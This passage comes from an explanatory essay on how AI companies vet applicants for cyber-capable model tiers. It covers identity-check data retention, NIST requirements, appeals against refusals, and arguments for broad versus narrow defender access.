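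The records from the top tier are more sensitive, though, because they connect a legal name with an interest in breaking into computers or altering viruses. Anthropic's cyber programme also requires most participants to let it retain their data, which may describe unfixed flaws, so a thief who obtained both sets of records would know whom to target and how.

NIST's rules would limit some of this. They allow an identity service to process only the personal information it needs to establish identity, prevent fraud and support decisions about access. The service must tell applicants which details are required and what happens if they decline. It must also get explicit consent to use biometrics and publish how long it keeps them by default. Anthropic's help page gives no retention period for the data Persona holds, which makes it harder for a user to weigh the drawbacks before agreeing.

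### Reapplying is not an appeal

If attackers are rare, most people a check refuses are honest. Even if all ten attackers in the example applied for the top tier, they would account for only nine of the 409 refusals, about 2%. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that someone is dangerous, and a provider that treats it as final will mostly hurt people who did nothing wrong.

NIST requires identity services to offer a way to resolve failures and delays, make it easy to find and use, and assess whether it settles complaints. Neither cyber programme offers as much. OpenAI's support staff can't override a finding that an account is ineligible. Anthropic tells rejected applicants that they can reapply, ideally with stronger evidence, but its programme page mentions no way to have the original decision reviewed. Reapplying helps applicants who forgot a certificate much more than those whose evidence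 was good but was misjudged by the reviewer or the reviewer's software.

There is a case for keeping refusals vague. NIST tells identity services to stop failed applicants from working out which of their details matched official records, because a thief could use that information to correct stolen data. NIST also recommends referring anyone who fails an online fraud check to a specially trained member of staff, who must see a summary of what went wrong. An honest applicant can then get a proper review without anyone explaining the fraud checks to them.

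Appeals would also let in some attackers. In the example with ten malicious applicants, suppose appeals gave access to three-quarters of the honest people refused and one in ten of the attackers refused. That would help 300 honest people and raise the average number of attackers admitted from 1 to 1.9. This seems worth it for the lower cyber tiers, which withhold the most dangerous help. For the top tier, a provider could reasonably demand stronger proof on appeal, but it should still have someone who can correct an obvious error.

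### Broad or narrow access for defenders

Some security professionals object more to how few people get access than to the checks themselves. In June 2026, after the US government restricted Anthropic's two strongest models, executives and researchers at companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos asked the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

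They were protesting against a government restriction, but much of their argument also applies to a company's vetting programme. An attacker needs only one weakness, while defenders have to protect every hospital, water utility and small bank. Attackers can also use models that nobody controls. If only large firms get the best tools, the organisations with the oldest systems and smallest staffs fall further behind. Pesoli and colleagues add that defenders cannot safely depend on a few companies for access, since those companies can change their prices or rules.

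Narrow access is worse when the selection process is opaque. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies early access to new models, as possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. A small utility has little chance of getting a place when large companies are competing for it, especially if the rules for joining are unpublished.

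The strongest argument for narrow access is that a few defenders can protect many people. Mozilla reported that Anthropic's restricted Mythos model had identified 271 bugs for a single release of its Firefox browser, 180 of them serious security flaws. Once Mozilla fixed them, everyone who installed the update benefited without needing access to Mythos.

More people looking for flaws would not necessarily lead to more repairs. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is shifting to checking reports and to writing and releasing patches. This is especially hard for open-source projects, whose maintainers may receive reports as fast as AI tools can produce them but can't hire reviewers as quickly. If ten thousand more researchers got a model that finds flaws, volunteer maintainers might spend their time sorting through duplicate reports while attackers used flaws the volunteers had not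 yet gotten to.

That is a reason to give maintainers and system operators better help with repairs, and most of this help needs no special access. Anthropic says its generally available models can review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts without approval. Narrow access most hurts defenders who need to prove that a flaw is real or test whether a repair works, as Karin Holt wants to. Someone who can't do that must trust the patch or pay a specialist.

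OpenAI is trying to widen access in two ways. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months. It gave priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. This funding doesn't change who may apply for Red. OpenAI also lets approved partners use the restricted models on their customers' behalf, and by September partners had announced more than 35 products and services. OpenAI says the partners do not pass their access to the models on to customers.

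A small water utility could therefore get an expert test of its systems without a hardware key, a certified tester or an application of its own. It would still need a partner willing to do the work at a price it could afford. Serving customers through partners also doesn't help independent researchers, who want to use the model themselves.
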